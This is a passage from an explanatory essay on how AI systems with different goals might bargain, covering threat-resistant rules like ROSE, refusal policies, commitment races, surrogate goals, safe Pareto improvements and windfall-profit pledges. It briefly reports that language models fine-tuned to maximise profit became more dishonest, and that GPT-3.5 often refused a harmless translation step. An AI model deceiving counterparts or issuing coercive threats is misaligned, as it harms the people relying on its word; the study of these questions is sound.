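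One commenter saw nothing wrong with such gains, arguing that if an action would make someone $10 better off, it is reasonable to pay them $10 not to take it. Some conditional threats are also defensive. In the commenter's example, a homeowner can defend a store of gold, which makes stealing it much worse for a thief, and the thief ought to take that threat seriously. If the thief could make better use of the gold, then under ROSE the owner would hand it over and the thief would pay what the owner could have made from it. But paying people not to do harm still gives them a reason to look for profitable ways to do it.

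Another commenter complained that ROSE gives too little to people who do something useful. Bob the baker has baked a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Since he has no use for it, ROSE has her pay him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. He could avoid the loss only by getting her to promise him $1.01 before he spent anything. If there were only an even chance that she would want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. Similarly, an AI that had already made a discovery useful only to its rival would get almost nothing for it.

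Bob would do better if he could commit to a price. Suppose the loaf is worth $5 to Alice, and Bob can commit to handing it over only if she pays $5. He gets $5 when he moves first and nothing when he moves second, so the formula gives him $2.50. But the formula also gives $2.50 to an extortionist who can commit to doing $5 of harm to Alice unless she pays $5. It is hard to see how a rule could pay Bob for his finished loaf without also paying the extortionist, unless it had an independent way to tell a withheld benefit from a harm.

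Diffractor later announced in the comments a rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work. The rule doesn't seem to have been published. Diffractor's posts after the ROSE value, up to December 2024, are about other subjects.

### ROSE without money

A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker may have no money with which to pay each other. Diffractor solves this by using weights as exchange rates. Every point on the Pareto frontier has weights that would make a merged agent choose it. If w₁ and w₂ are those weights, u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs, and I₁ and I₂ are the ideal payoffs, a point is a ROSE point when

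w₁ × (I₁ − u₁) = w₂ × (I₂ − u₂)

Both sides then give up the same amount, measured at the merged agent's exchange rate. Equal sacrifice requires a common unit, which AIs with different goals otherwise lack, and the weights provide one. Diffractor's general proof that such solutions exist doesn't cover ROSE, though Diffractor hoped to repair the proof.

Under ROSE, the disagreement point affects the result only by limiting what each side can ask for, because neither can ask for an outcome that leaves the other worse off than no deal. Once a side can ask for everything, it gains nothing by making the other's disagreement payoff worse. If utility is linear, a thumbtack maker that is certain to lose a war but can ruin the whole universe gets half of it under both Nash's rule and ROSE. If it also threatened to make staples, it could get everything under Nash's rule but would still get half under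 ROSE.

Every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who gets its ideal payoff. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a similar coin toss as the fallback. If the players fail to agree, a randomly chosen player picks the outcome. Among outcomes that give it the same payoff, that player must pick the one that is best for its rival, so it can't hurt its rival without gaining from it.

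*Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives axioms for another rule, which scales the parties' utilities so that each one's best outcome counts as 1 and then maximises the sum. A staple factory can't change what counts as 1, but it can change what counts as zero if zero stands for having no deal. With square-root utility, the parties share the universe equally if having no deal is at first worth nothing to either of them. If the thumbtack maker could then make a failed deal as bad for its rival as getting the whole universe is good, the thumbtack maker's share would rise to 80%.

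ROSE has a different weakness, since there may be several ROSE points. If a failed deal would leave both AIs with nothing, Alexander's universe of iron and brass has three: 200 crates of paperclips and 200 of thumbtacks, 225 of paperclips and 150 of thumbtacks, and 150 of paperclips and 225 of thumbtacks. Each AI would argue for the one it likes best.

Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which point to choose. In this example, neither AI gets less than 150 crates at any of the three points, so they can use 150 each as the fallback for a second round. That raises the lowest payoff at any ROSE point to 187.5 crates, and the next two rounds raise it to about 197 and 199. Diffractor hasn't proved that this always works. Another participant objected that a stubborn party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute.

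### Why weapons that win wars still pay

ROSE makes the staple factory useless as a threat, but it hardly changes the value of a weapon that can capture resources. The buttons in the threat-resistance test only destroy, whereas a weapon of this kind also improves what its owner can get for itself, and ROSE counts that improvement. If the alternative to a deal is war and utility is linear, ROSE gives the same shares as Nash's rule, 58% at 60% odds of winning and 66% at 70%. In the guns-and-butter model at m = 1, with war destroying a fifth of the pool, each AI would therefore still put 44 of its 100 units into arms. With square-root utility, raising the paperclip maker's odds from 60% to 70% moves its share from 58.6% to 67.1% under ROSE, and from 59.2% to 68.3% under Nash's rule.

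ROSE does better if the AIs would live in peace without a deal. Suppose each would keep half of the universe unless one of them attacked, and treat an attack as a move in the game. A war would still destroy a fifth of the resource. By the two-player formula, each side gets half if neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. If one side has a higher chance than that, it gets exactly what it expects from war, which is 56% if its chance of winning is 70%. These are the same terms that equal baselines produced, so each AI would still need some arms for deterrence.

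A bargaining rule can ignore an act that an AI would carry out only to influence the talks, but not an attack that would give the attacker 56% of the universe, because an AI that could get that much by fighting won't accept less.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies procedures for dividing a surplus when each party's disagreement payoff is secret. Under its conditions, if the procedure always ends in an efficient deal, a party's expected payoff can't depend on that secret. Because the talks never fail, a weak party could copy everything a strong one says and get the same terms, so secret weapons would gain their owner nothing. But the procedure would have to give each party as much as its strongest possible version would get from war, since that version would otherwise walk out. Suppose a single gun guarantees victory over an unarmed rival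 and war destroys a fifth of the universe. To make secret arming pointless, two unarmed AIs would each have to receive 0.8 of the universe, which is impossible because the shares add up to more than the whole.

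## Can an agent make threats against it unprofitable by the way it responds?

The ROSE value makes some threats worthless, but only if both AIs agree to use it. An AI can choose how to respond to threats without its rival's agreement. If rivals can predict its response, they will threaten it only when they expect to gain.

### Flat refusal

The simplest policy is never to give in. A threatener gains nothing from the harm itself, so if it foresees the refusal, it has no reason to make the threat. The policy doesn't deter someone who would benefit from carrying out a warning. For example, a bank repossesses a house after missed payments to recover its money, and would do this even if the warning had never persuaded anyone to pay, so a borrower who ignores the bank on principle loses the house.

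Refusing a threat leaves an agent worse off than giving in when the threatener failed to predict the refusal or has already committed to carrying out the threat. In Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve will crash if the opponent has no steering wheel. In the staple example, a thumbtack maker that is certain to lose a war can demand 60% of the universe. The paperclip maker keeps 0.4 if it gives in and ends up with −0.2 if it refuses.

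### Graded refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and decision theory, proposed giving in sometimes, but rarely enough that the threatener does worse than it would under a fair deal. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one offers the other $4. If the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six, the proposer averages just under $5 and would have done better by offering an even split. The responder still gets $4 most of the time, whereas always refusing would leave them with nothing.

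In general, let f be what the threatener would get from a fair deal, g what it gets if the target gives in, and r what it gets if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. The target must give in with a probability just below

(f − r) / (g − r)

A LessWrong contributor applied this policy to a game of Chicken in which going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, so swerving while the other goes straight must be worth −1. The limit on the probability of swerving is 102/105, or about 97.1%, because an opponent who always goes straight would then also average 2. Against such an opponent, a driver therefore swerves 97% of the time, and the opponent averages 1.85 instead of the 2 it would have got from the coin toss.

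The table applies the formula to this game and to earlier examples. Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. A fair deal gives Alice nothing and gives the thumbtack maker the 10% it could get without staples. The last three columns show the target's payoff if the threatener goes ahead anyway.

| Threat | Limit on giving in | Target always gives in | Target gives in at the limit | Target never gives in |
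|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $6 of $10 | 83% | 4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Go straight in Chicken | 97% | −1 | −3.8 | −100 |
| Alice's button | 33% | −1,000 | −7,000 | −10,000 |
| Alice's button, if Bob retaliates | 71% | −1,000 | −3,900 | −11,000 |
| Staples, for 60% of the universe | 17% | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Graded refusal works well in Chicken because a crash is so bad for the opponent that a 3% risk deters it. But the thumbtack maker expects to get nothing from a war, with or without staples, so the paperclip maker has to refuse more than five times in six. The policy therefore gives the least protection against desperate parties, which have the most reason to make threats.

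It also doesn't remove the incentive to build weapons that improve the odds of winning a war. A paperclip maker with a 70% chance of victory would rather fight than accept an equal split, so if the thumbtack maker considers that split fair, the formula gives a negative number. If the thumbtack maker instead accepts the Nash share as fair, the paperclip maker keeps everything it gained from its weapons.

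Graded refusal requires the target to know the threatener's payoffs. When the target knows nothing about them, supporters of graded refusal recommend flat refusal instead. A proposer can also exploit graded refusal by making repeated offers. It can first offer $1, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and then offer $5 if the first offer fails. This earns the proposer about $7.20 on average. The responder can prevent this by rejecting even a fair second offer, but it would then lose deals with people who had honestly changed their minds.

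Some threateners might also disguise their threats as natural hazards. Everyone swerves for a boulder rolling down the road, so a threatener might try to get the same response, perhaps by sending a machine that can't negotiate. Defenders of the policy answer that the target should treat the machine as a threat from whoever sent it. This only works if the target can tell such machines from real boulders.

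The threatener can choose a fixed policy too. Threateners leave a target alone if they foresee that it will always refuse, but a target gives in if it foresees that the threatener will carry out its threats whatever the target does. Threatening an AI known to practise graded refusal may be irrational, but a rival might have committed itself to carrying out threats earlier, when it expected a more timid opponent.

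### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents that care only about consequences will rush to make commitments. Such an agent gives in to a rival that has already committed, because by then giving in has the best consequences, so each agent wants to commit first. The order depends on what the agents know rather than on clock time. An AI that studies its rival's commitments before choosing its own has in effect moved second, so it has a reason to commit before it understands the situation.

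In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. In the square-root example at 70% odds, the two solutions differ by only half a percentage point, but the AIs would destroy a fifth of the universe over that difference. Under graded refusal, the thumbtack maker would give in about 98% of the time.

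Kokotajlo isn't sure commitment races will be a big problem, but doubts that intelligence alone will prevent them, because AIs might commit themselves before they are wise enough to see the danger. An AI could also change its own code to bind itself more firmly than a person can.

A simple example shows how much this race could waste. Two equally strong AIs with linear utility expect 0.4 each from war and 0.5 each from an equal split. Each can bind itself to demand 58%. If only one commits, the other accepts 0.42, which is better than war. If both commit, they fight. When neither can see the other's choice in time, in one equilibrium each commits with 80% probability. War then breaks out 64% of the time, and each AI expects about 0.44, compared with 0.5 from an equal split.

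Making commitments is like arming in that each AI gains by getting ahead, and both lose if they both try. But an AI that falls behind in weapons can restore the balance by building its own, while an AI that sees its rival's commitment can only make things worse by adding one. Arms also use up resources even if nobody fights, whereas commitments use almost none and cause losses when they conflict.

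*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI [artificial superintelligence] can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI avoid modelling its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Another proposal would make commitments binding only after a mandatory delay, during which each side could withdraw in response to the other's decisions. Its author acknowledged that this would start new races.

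### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Even without a race, AIs from different developers may have different ideas of a fair deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied games with several efficient outcomes, each supported by some principle. One outcome might produce the highest total, for example, while another does the most for the worse-off player. Some demands have no such support. If the two players' possible payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle favors the second outcome.

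Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs typically cooperated. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both agents had learned the same principle and much worse when they had learned different ones. In one game, agents sometimes mistook their partner's use of a different principle for cheating and punished it.

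The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its set, and it punished only real cheating. Cooperation now failed only when the two sets had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent that exploits flexible ones.

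Arming could make such disagreements worse. At even odds, a rule that starts from war and one that starts from equal baselines give the same split, but at 70% odds in the linear example their splits differ by a tenth of the universe.

### Surrogate goals

Since no policy of refusal deters every threat, an AI might also try to make failed threats less harmful. Baumann proposed doing this with a surrogate goal, which is a meaningless extra goal. For example, the paperclip maker could adopt an aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across and respond to threats to make them just as it responds to threats to make staples. The thumbtack maker could then threaten to make spheres. If the paperclip maker refused and the thumbtack maker carried out the threat, it would produce some harmless spheres.

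A surrogate goal doesn't make threats less profitable. The thumbtack maker can still raise its share from 10% to 60%, so it has as much reason to build a sphere factory as it had to build a staple factory. The surrogate goal helps if the talks fail, because the paperclip maker then ends up with 0.8 by its original values instead of −0.2. Threats might even become more common, because other agents that would have punished a real atrocity may not care about spheres.

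Combining a surrogate goal with graded refusal would address both problems. In the table above, a paperclip maker that gave in one time in six averaged −0.1 if the thumbtack maker went ahead with its threat. If the thumbtack maker threatens to make spheres instead, the same policy leaves the paperclip maker with about 0.73 by its original values, and the thumbtack maker still gains nothing.

The AI has to choose its refusal policy as if the spheres mattered to it. Otherwise it would refuse every time, since refusal no longer does it any real harm, and a rival that foresaw this would go back to threatening staples. An AI may therefore need to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The mutual inspection in a value handshake could help convince the rival that the aversion to spheres is real, but the parties would need to keep that aversion out of the successor's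 goals.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive a target the surrogate goal is compared with the original. Threateners will ignore a surrogate that is less attractive, while one that is more attractive may draw threats against the AI that nobody would otherwise have made.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) showed that surrogate goals belong to a broader class of changes to bargaining, which they called safe Pareto improvements. These changes leave every party at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have bargained, so the parties don't have to agree on who would have won.

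*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second player has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for it. Before playing, the two agree to play a "token game" whose result determines what they do in the real one.

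| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player dares in the token game, the second really concedes and the first gives it 3 out of the 8. If both dare, a random draw gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change what either player prefers, so they should play the token game exactly as they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes a version of this: once players discard options that are always worse, they play games with the same structure in corresponding ways.

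Daring is as good a strategy as before because the structure stays the same. Improving the payoffs also depends largely on the second player's unused option. Without it, each outcome in which one player swerves is already efficient, so there is no room for improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game that isn't purely competitive, players can get around this by selling an outside party a contract tied to the token result. Two AIs with nobody else to deal with couldn't do this.

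*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers agents that bargain through computer programs that can respond to each other. The programs make their usual demands, but if those demands conflict, they renegotiate by switching to an outcome that is better for both agents. Under certain assumptions, renegotiation leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded.

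This safety net can encourage larger demands. In the commitment race above, an AI that conceded to a demand for 58% got 0.42. If renegotiation guaranteed each AI the same 0.42 after a clash, neither would lose anything by demanding 58%. Both might then demand it and get 0.42 each, less than the 0.44 they expected when a clash meant war. Before agreeing to renegotiate, an AI would therefore want to know that its rival's demands wouldn't grow as a result.

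The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, says an advantage of these methods is that they can reduce losses from conflict without shifting bargaining power. But a party that had more power because of its weapons or staple factories would keep that power, so the incentive to build them remains.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat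 exactly as often as it gave in to the first before adopting the goal.

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the desired responses. A third split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, then responded to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

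The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 responses per scenario. They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The surrogate goal should have made no difference in these scenarios.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
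| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, and it had little or no effect on scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, leaving valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

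The models' ordinary behaviour also made the test harder to run. Some seemed inclined never to give in, so the researchers told them that giving in is sometimes rational. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones, so the researchers had to tell them to ignore pointless threats.

The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. Real targets can also retaliate, make counteroffers or call the police, and the equivalent response to a surrogate threat is then less clear. The experiment tested only how targets respond. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so the results don't show whether threateners would actually target it instead. The models were also from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones.

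In a separate bargaining experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models to maximise profit. The models got better deals but became more dishonest, which could make their stated commitments and ideas of fairness harder to trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Its researchers say that, in their informal experience, the models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with a lot of background.

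## Would merging before relative power is known remove the incentive to arm?

A paperclip maker that already has a 70% chance of winning a war will want terms that reflect those odds. Earlier, when neither AI knows which of them will be stronger, both might accept terms that ignore strength. Philosophers call this lack of knowledge about one's own position a veil of ignorance. If the two AIs merge while neither knows this, with fixed shares, neither remains a separate party that could gain from weapons.

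### A certain half or a gamble

Suppose each AI has an even chance of becoming the stronger one, and a later merger would give the stronger one 80% of the universe and the weaker one 20%. With square-root utility, waiting gives each an expected utility of ½√0.8 + ½√0.2, or about 0.671. Merging now guarantees each half of the universe, which is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, so both prefer to merge now. Each would also prefer a guaranteed 46% to waiting. With linear utility, waiting and merging now are both worth 0.5, so the only gain from merging early is what the AIs would have spent on arms.

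That saving could be large or tiny. In the earlier examples, arming wasted half of everything in the guns-and-butter model but only 0.02% of the prize when the AIs were bargaining over a vast future.

### When both expect to be stronger

Now suppose that each AI is 70% sure that it will be the stronger. With linear utility, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 from waiting. These expectations can't both be right, since they add up to 1.24. But each AI will refuse an equal merger unless it expects arming to waste more than about 19% of the universe.

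The table shows how much waste would persuade both AIs to accept equal shares at other levels of confidence.

| Each AI's confidence that it will be stronger | Waste needed, linear utility | Waste needed, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 11% | 2% |
| 70% | 19% | 13% |
| 80% | 26% | 23% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

If arming would waste half of everything, the AIs would merge on equal terms even if each was certain of coming out ahead. If it would waste only 0.02%, two AIs with linear utility would refuse to merge once each put its own chance of coming out ahead above about 50.02%. AIs with square-root utility dislike the gamble, so even if arming wasted nothing, they would refuse only if each put its chance above 58%.

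### Critch's theorem and bets on strength

The AIs could also deal with their disagreement by betting on it inside the merger. Under Critch's theorem, an efficient machine that serves two parties with different beliefs weights each party's expected utility in proportion to

starting weight × probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed

Critch illustrates the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give one of them the whole cake or split it. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. The robot reaches this policy by starting with equal weights and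 shifting them to 90-10 in favour of whoever predicted the colour.

Critch doesn't apply the theorem to forecasts of power, but it seems to follow that the weights could again favour the stronger party. Suppose the merged AI will run a test to find out which party would have been stronger, and each is 70% sure the result will be in its favour. If their weights start equal, the efficient successor changes them to 70-30 in favour of the party that the test shows would have been stronger. With square-root utility, that party's goal gets about 84% of the universe, more than the 80% it would have had by waiting. With linear utility, it gets everything.

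Both parties would sign this deal. In the linear case, each expects 0.7 from it, compared with 0.62 from waiting and 0.5 from an equal merger. So the bet removes the reason to refuse an early merger, but it also makes the outcome depend on strength.

This brings back the incentive to arm only if a party can affect the test's result. Weapons won't help if the test depends on something neither party can change, such as which galaxy has more usable metal. But if it depends on the factories and designs that each brings to the merger, both will prepare for it. The parties could forbid such bets, but then two linear AIs that were each 70% sure would again refuse equal shares unless arming was wasteful enough.

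The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch considers this unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't, because the less informed party would want to learn it and might give up some weight in return. If two AIs shared their evidence and came to agree, they would have nothing to bet on and their weights would stay fixed.

### Bostrom's case for committing early

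In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about the people who build AI. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his discussion of collaboration, he thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit more, but hard to do so because few people yet recognise the project as important. For the time being, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

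Bostrom also suggested more definite promises. A company could commit to sharing all profits above some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. States could agree to do the same if one of them ever produced more than, say, 90% of the world's output.

The summary adds that people may find it easier than expected to compromise over shares because, as in the square-root case, each extra unit of wealth matters less to them than the last. That might change if wealth could one day buy people more years of life in which to enjoy it. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, which summarises a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, says that a tiny guaranteed share would satisfy many values, and that 0.00001% of future output might give everyone an income of $40,000. For eight billion people, that would require an economy tens of millions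 of times larger than today's. A party that is so easily satisfied has a strong reason to accept a small guaranteed share early, and its rivals lose almost nothing by granting it. This doesn't help with the paperclip and thumbtack makers, because a pure paperclip maker is never satisfied.

One participant in the reading group expected that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand, but that whoever gained an advantage would stop sharing. The participant saw hope only in what amounts to an early merger, with projects so intertwined from the beginning that no party could take control by cheating.

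### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea of sharing profits into a draft contract. AI companies would commit to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. They would sign before any company had a serious prospect of earning such profits.

In the illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company with profits of 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. One with profits of 20% would give away about a third and still keep far more than an equal merger would leave it.

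O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion a year. If the company has only a 1% chance of such success, they estimate the expected cost of the promise at about $649 million in today's money. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be 50 times as much, more than $32 billion. In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) warn that a company becomes less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall.

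The clause differs from a value handshake in two ways. The money goes to humanity at large, so signing doesn't insure a company against a rival's victory as a merger does. The expected benefits to the company are public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize its assets. The clause also shares profits without sharing control of the AI, so a signatory that wins keeps power it could use to avoid paying.

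### Does sharing the prize slow the race?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Firms in the model compete by cutting safety instead of buying arms. Each has a random level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and the less safety it has chosen, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

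In one standard case, two firms compete and each values a rival's safe victory at half its own. By the model's formulas, the race has a 23% risk of disaster, and each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58, where 1 is its own safe victory. If both pledge the whole prize to a cause that each values at 0.7, neither has any reason to cut safety, because the prize is worth the same to it whoever wins. The risk of disaster falls to zero, and each firm gets 0.7, which is more than it expected without the pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. Similarly, AIs have more reason to merge when arming would waste more.

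They also argue that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities. This holds in a close race. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where full safety sets a firm back by 1, it would run a 60% risk of disaster without the clause and expect a payoff of only 0.4, so it would rather keep the pledge. But it would prefer a weaker one, because pledging 68% of the prize is enough to make the race safe and leaves the leader with about 0.80.

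A leader with more than a small lead may want no clause. In this example, any leader ahead by more than 0.35 expects more than 0.7 without a clause, because it can win without cutting safety much. Under the model's assumptions about capability, the lead is this large about two thirds of the time. Bova and colleagues reach their more optimistic conclusion by comparing averages across many possible races, but a firm deciding whether to withdraw knows which race it is in.

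The result also depends on who spends the money. If the winner can spend the pledged prize on its favourite causes, winning is again worth more than losing. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises this concern about clauses that leave the spending to company leaders. One suggestion in the discussion there was to let shareholders distribute the money in proportion to their holdings. For shareholders who already give to charity, this might be the same as having no clause. The schemes in the 2020 report appear to avoid the problem by paying into a trust that the developer doesn't control.

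### Keeping the promise once somebody has won

Every winner in the model would gain by keeping the whole prize once the race was over, since it would get 1 instead of 0.7. Two AIs that promise each other equal shares but stay separate have the same problem. If one could later get 80% of the universe by force or the threat of it, keeping its promise would mean giving up 30% of the universe, and the weaker AI couldn't punish it for cheating.

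Any company that owed large sums under a windfall clause would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might find loopholes, win every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They also suggest that signatories make small payments before any windfall, partly as evidence that they intended the contract to be binding.

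Even an honest court might not make a developer keep its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* leaves open when a developer would do better to break the contract and pay damages, and when a court would order it to perform instead. If a court based damages on the promise's expected value at signing, the company in the 2060 example could pay $649 million, plus interest, to escape owing $488 billion a year.

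OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits is an example of an early promise that came under pressure. According to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, first-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* says a rule change had already set the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that compounded, the cap would reach 1,000 times the investment in about 13 years. The same post points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, the first investors would reach the original cap at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI had by 2025.

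In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped structure. The company said the cap had made sense when a single AI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, *OpenAI can not have money both ways*, 2025). That October, Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now held equity worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone.

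The nonprofit received something valuable in exchange, so this looks more like a renegotiation than a broken promise. But in an extreme success, the nonprofit would originally have received everything above the cap, and now it would receive an owner's share. OpenAI made the change when the cap was close to costing investors money, which fits the warning that such promises get harder to keep as success becomes more likely.

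A company can reduce this problem by handing over shares now instead of promising profits later. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. Investors would then know about the commitment before buying shares in its coming stock market listing. But the fund would sit within the company, and Anthropic had not yet explained how it would be governed.

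### Parties who can't sign

A veil of ignorance protects only the parties to the agreement. Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up part of its prize while others keep theirs. That safeguard fails if a new competitor appears later. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer companies outside the clause, which would make a signatory less likely to win. Two merged AIs would face the same problem with a third, and would need arms against it, though not against each other.

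People and countries with little influence over AI may have no part in negotiating a merger. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) finds that past international schemes for sharing benefits have rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research but usually do not receive the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. A party absent from the negotiations could get a share only if those present chose to give it one, perhaps because they cared about it or feared it would become powerful later.

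Alexander's two AIs can't sign early either, because they develop in different galaxies and know their own strength by the time they meet. That knowledge can be enough to prevent an equal merger, even if neither knows the other's strength. Suppose each AI is equally likely to be strong, medium or weak, and utility is linear. Without a merger, AIs of the same strength would get half each, an AI one level stronger than its rival would get 65%, and an AI two levels stronger would get 80%. A strong AI expects 65% on average, so it refuses equal shares. A medium AI can then infer that any rival willing to sign is medium or weak. It expects 57.5% against such rivals, so it refuses too, leaving only weak AIs to sign. All three types would accept equal shares only if arming would waste at least 23% of the total.

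Companies may face a similar difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a windfall clause is evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon, because its managers have a duty to shareholders. A company that suspected it was ahead would have reason not to sign.

### Arming before the early talks

The disagreement point for an early merger is what each party expects from waiting. A party can improve that expectation before the talks begin, just as it could when the two sides merged on the predicted result of a race. Suppose the paperclip maker's head start convinces both AIs that it has a 60% chance of becoming the stronger one. With linear utility and no waste from arming, it expects 56% of the universe from waiting and the thumbtack maker expects 44%, so they merge on those terms. Each extra ten percentage points in an AI's chance of becoming the stronger one adds 6% of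 the universe to its share, or about 5% if arming would waste a fifth of the universe and the two AIs split the savings from merging equally.

The AIs could insist on equal shares regardless of any head start. If arming would waste a fifth of the universe, the leading AI would accept equal shares until its chance of becoming the stronger one passed 71%. Small leads would then bring no reward, but each side would still have to stop its rival from building a large one. Critch also notes that a party may exaggerate what it could get without a deal to obtain a higher weight. That should be easier early on, when there is less evidence to check its claim.

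Talks held earlier still, before anyone has a head start, would have to be between the AIs' makers, because AIs that can check each other's goals and hand everything to a successor will appear only after their makers have been competing for some time. The makers wouldn't yet be able to build the successor, so they could exchange only promises. They could get closer to a merger by pooling their computers and researchers in one project, so that none of them could build a rival AI alone. But they would still have to negotiate how much say each had in the project, and whoever brought more computers could ask for a larger say.

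## Are states and AI companies racing now for a better place in a later bargain?

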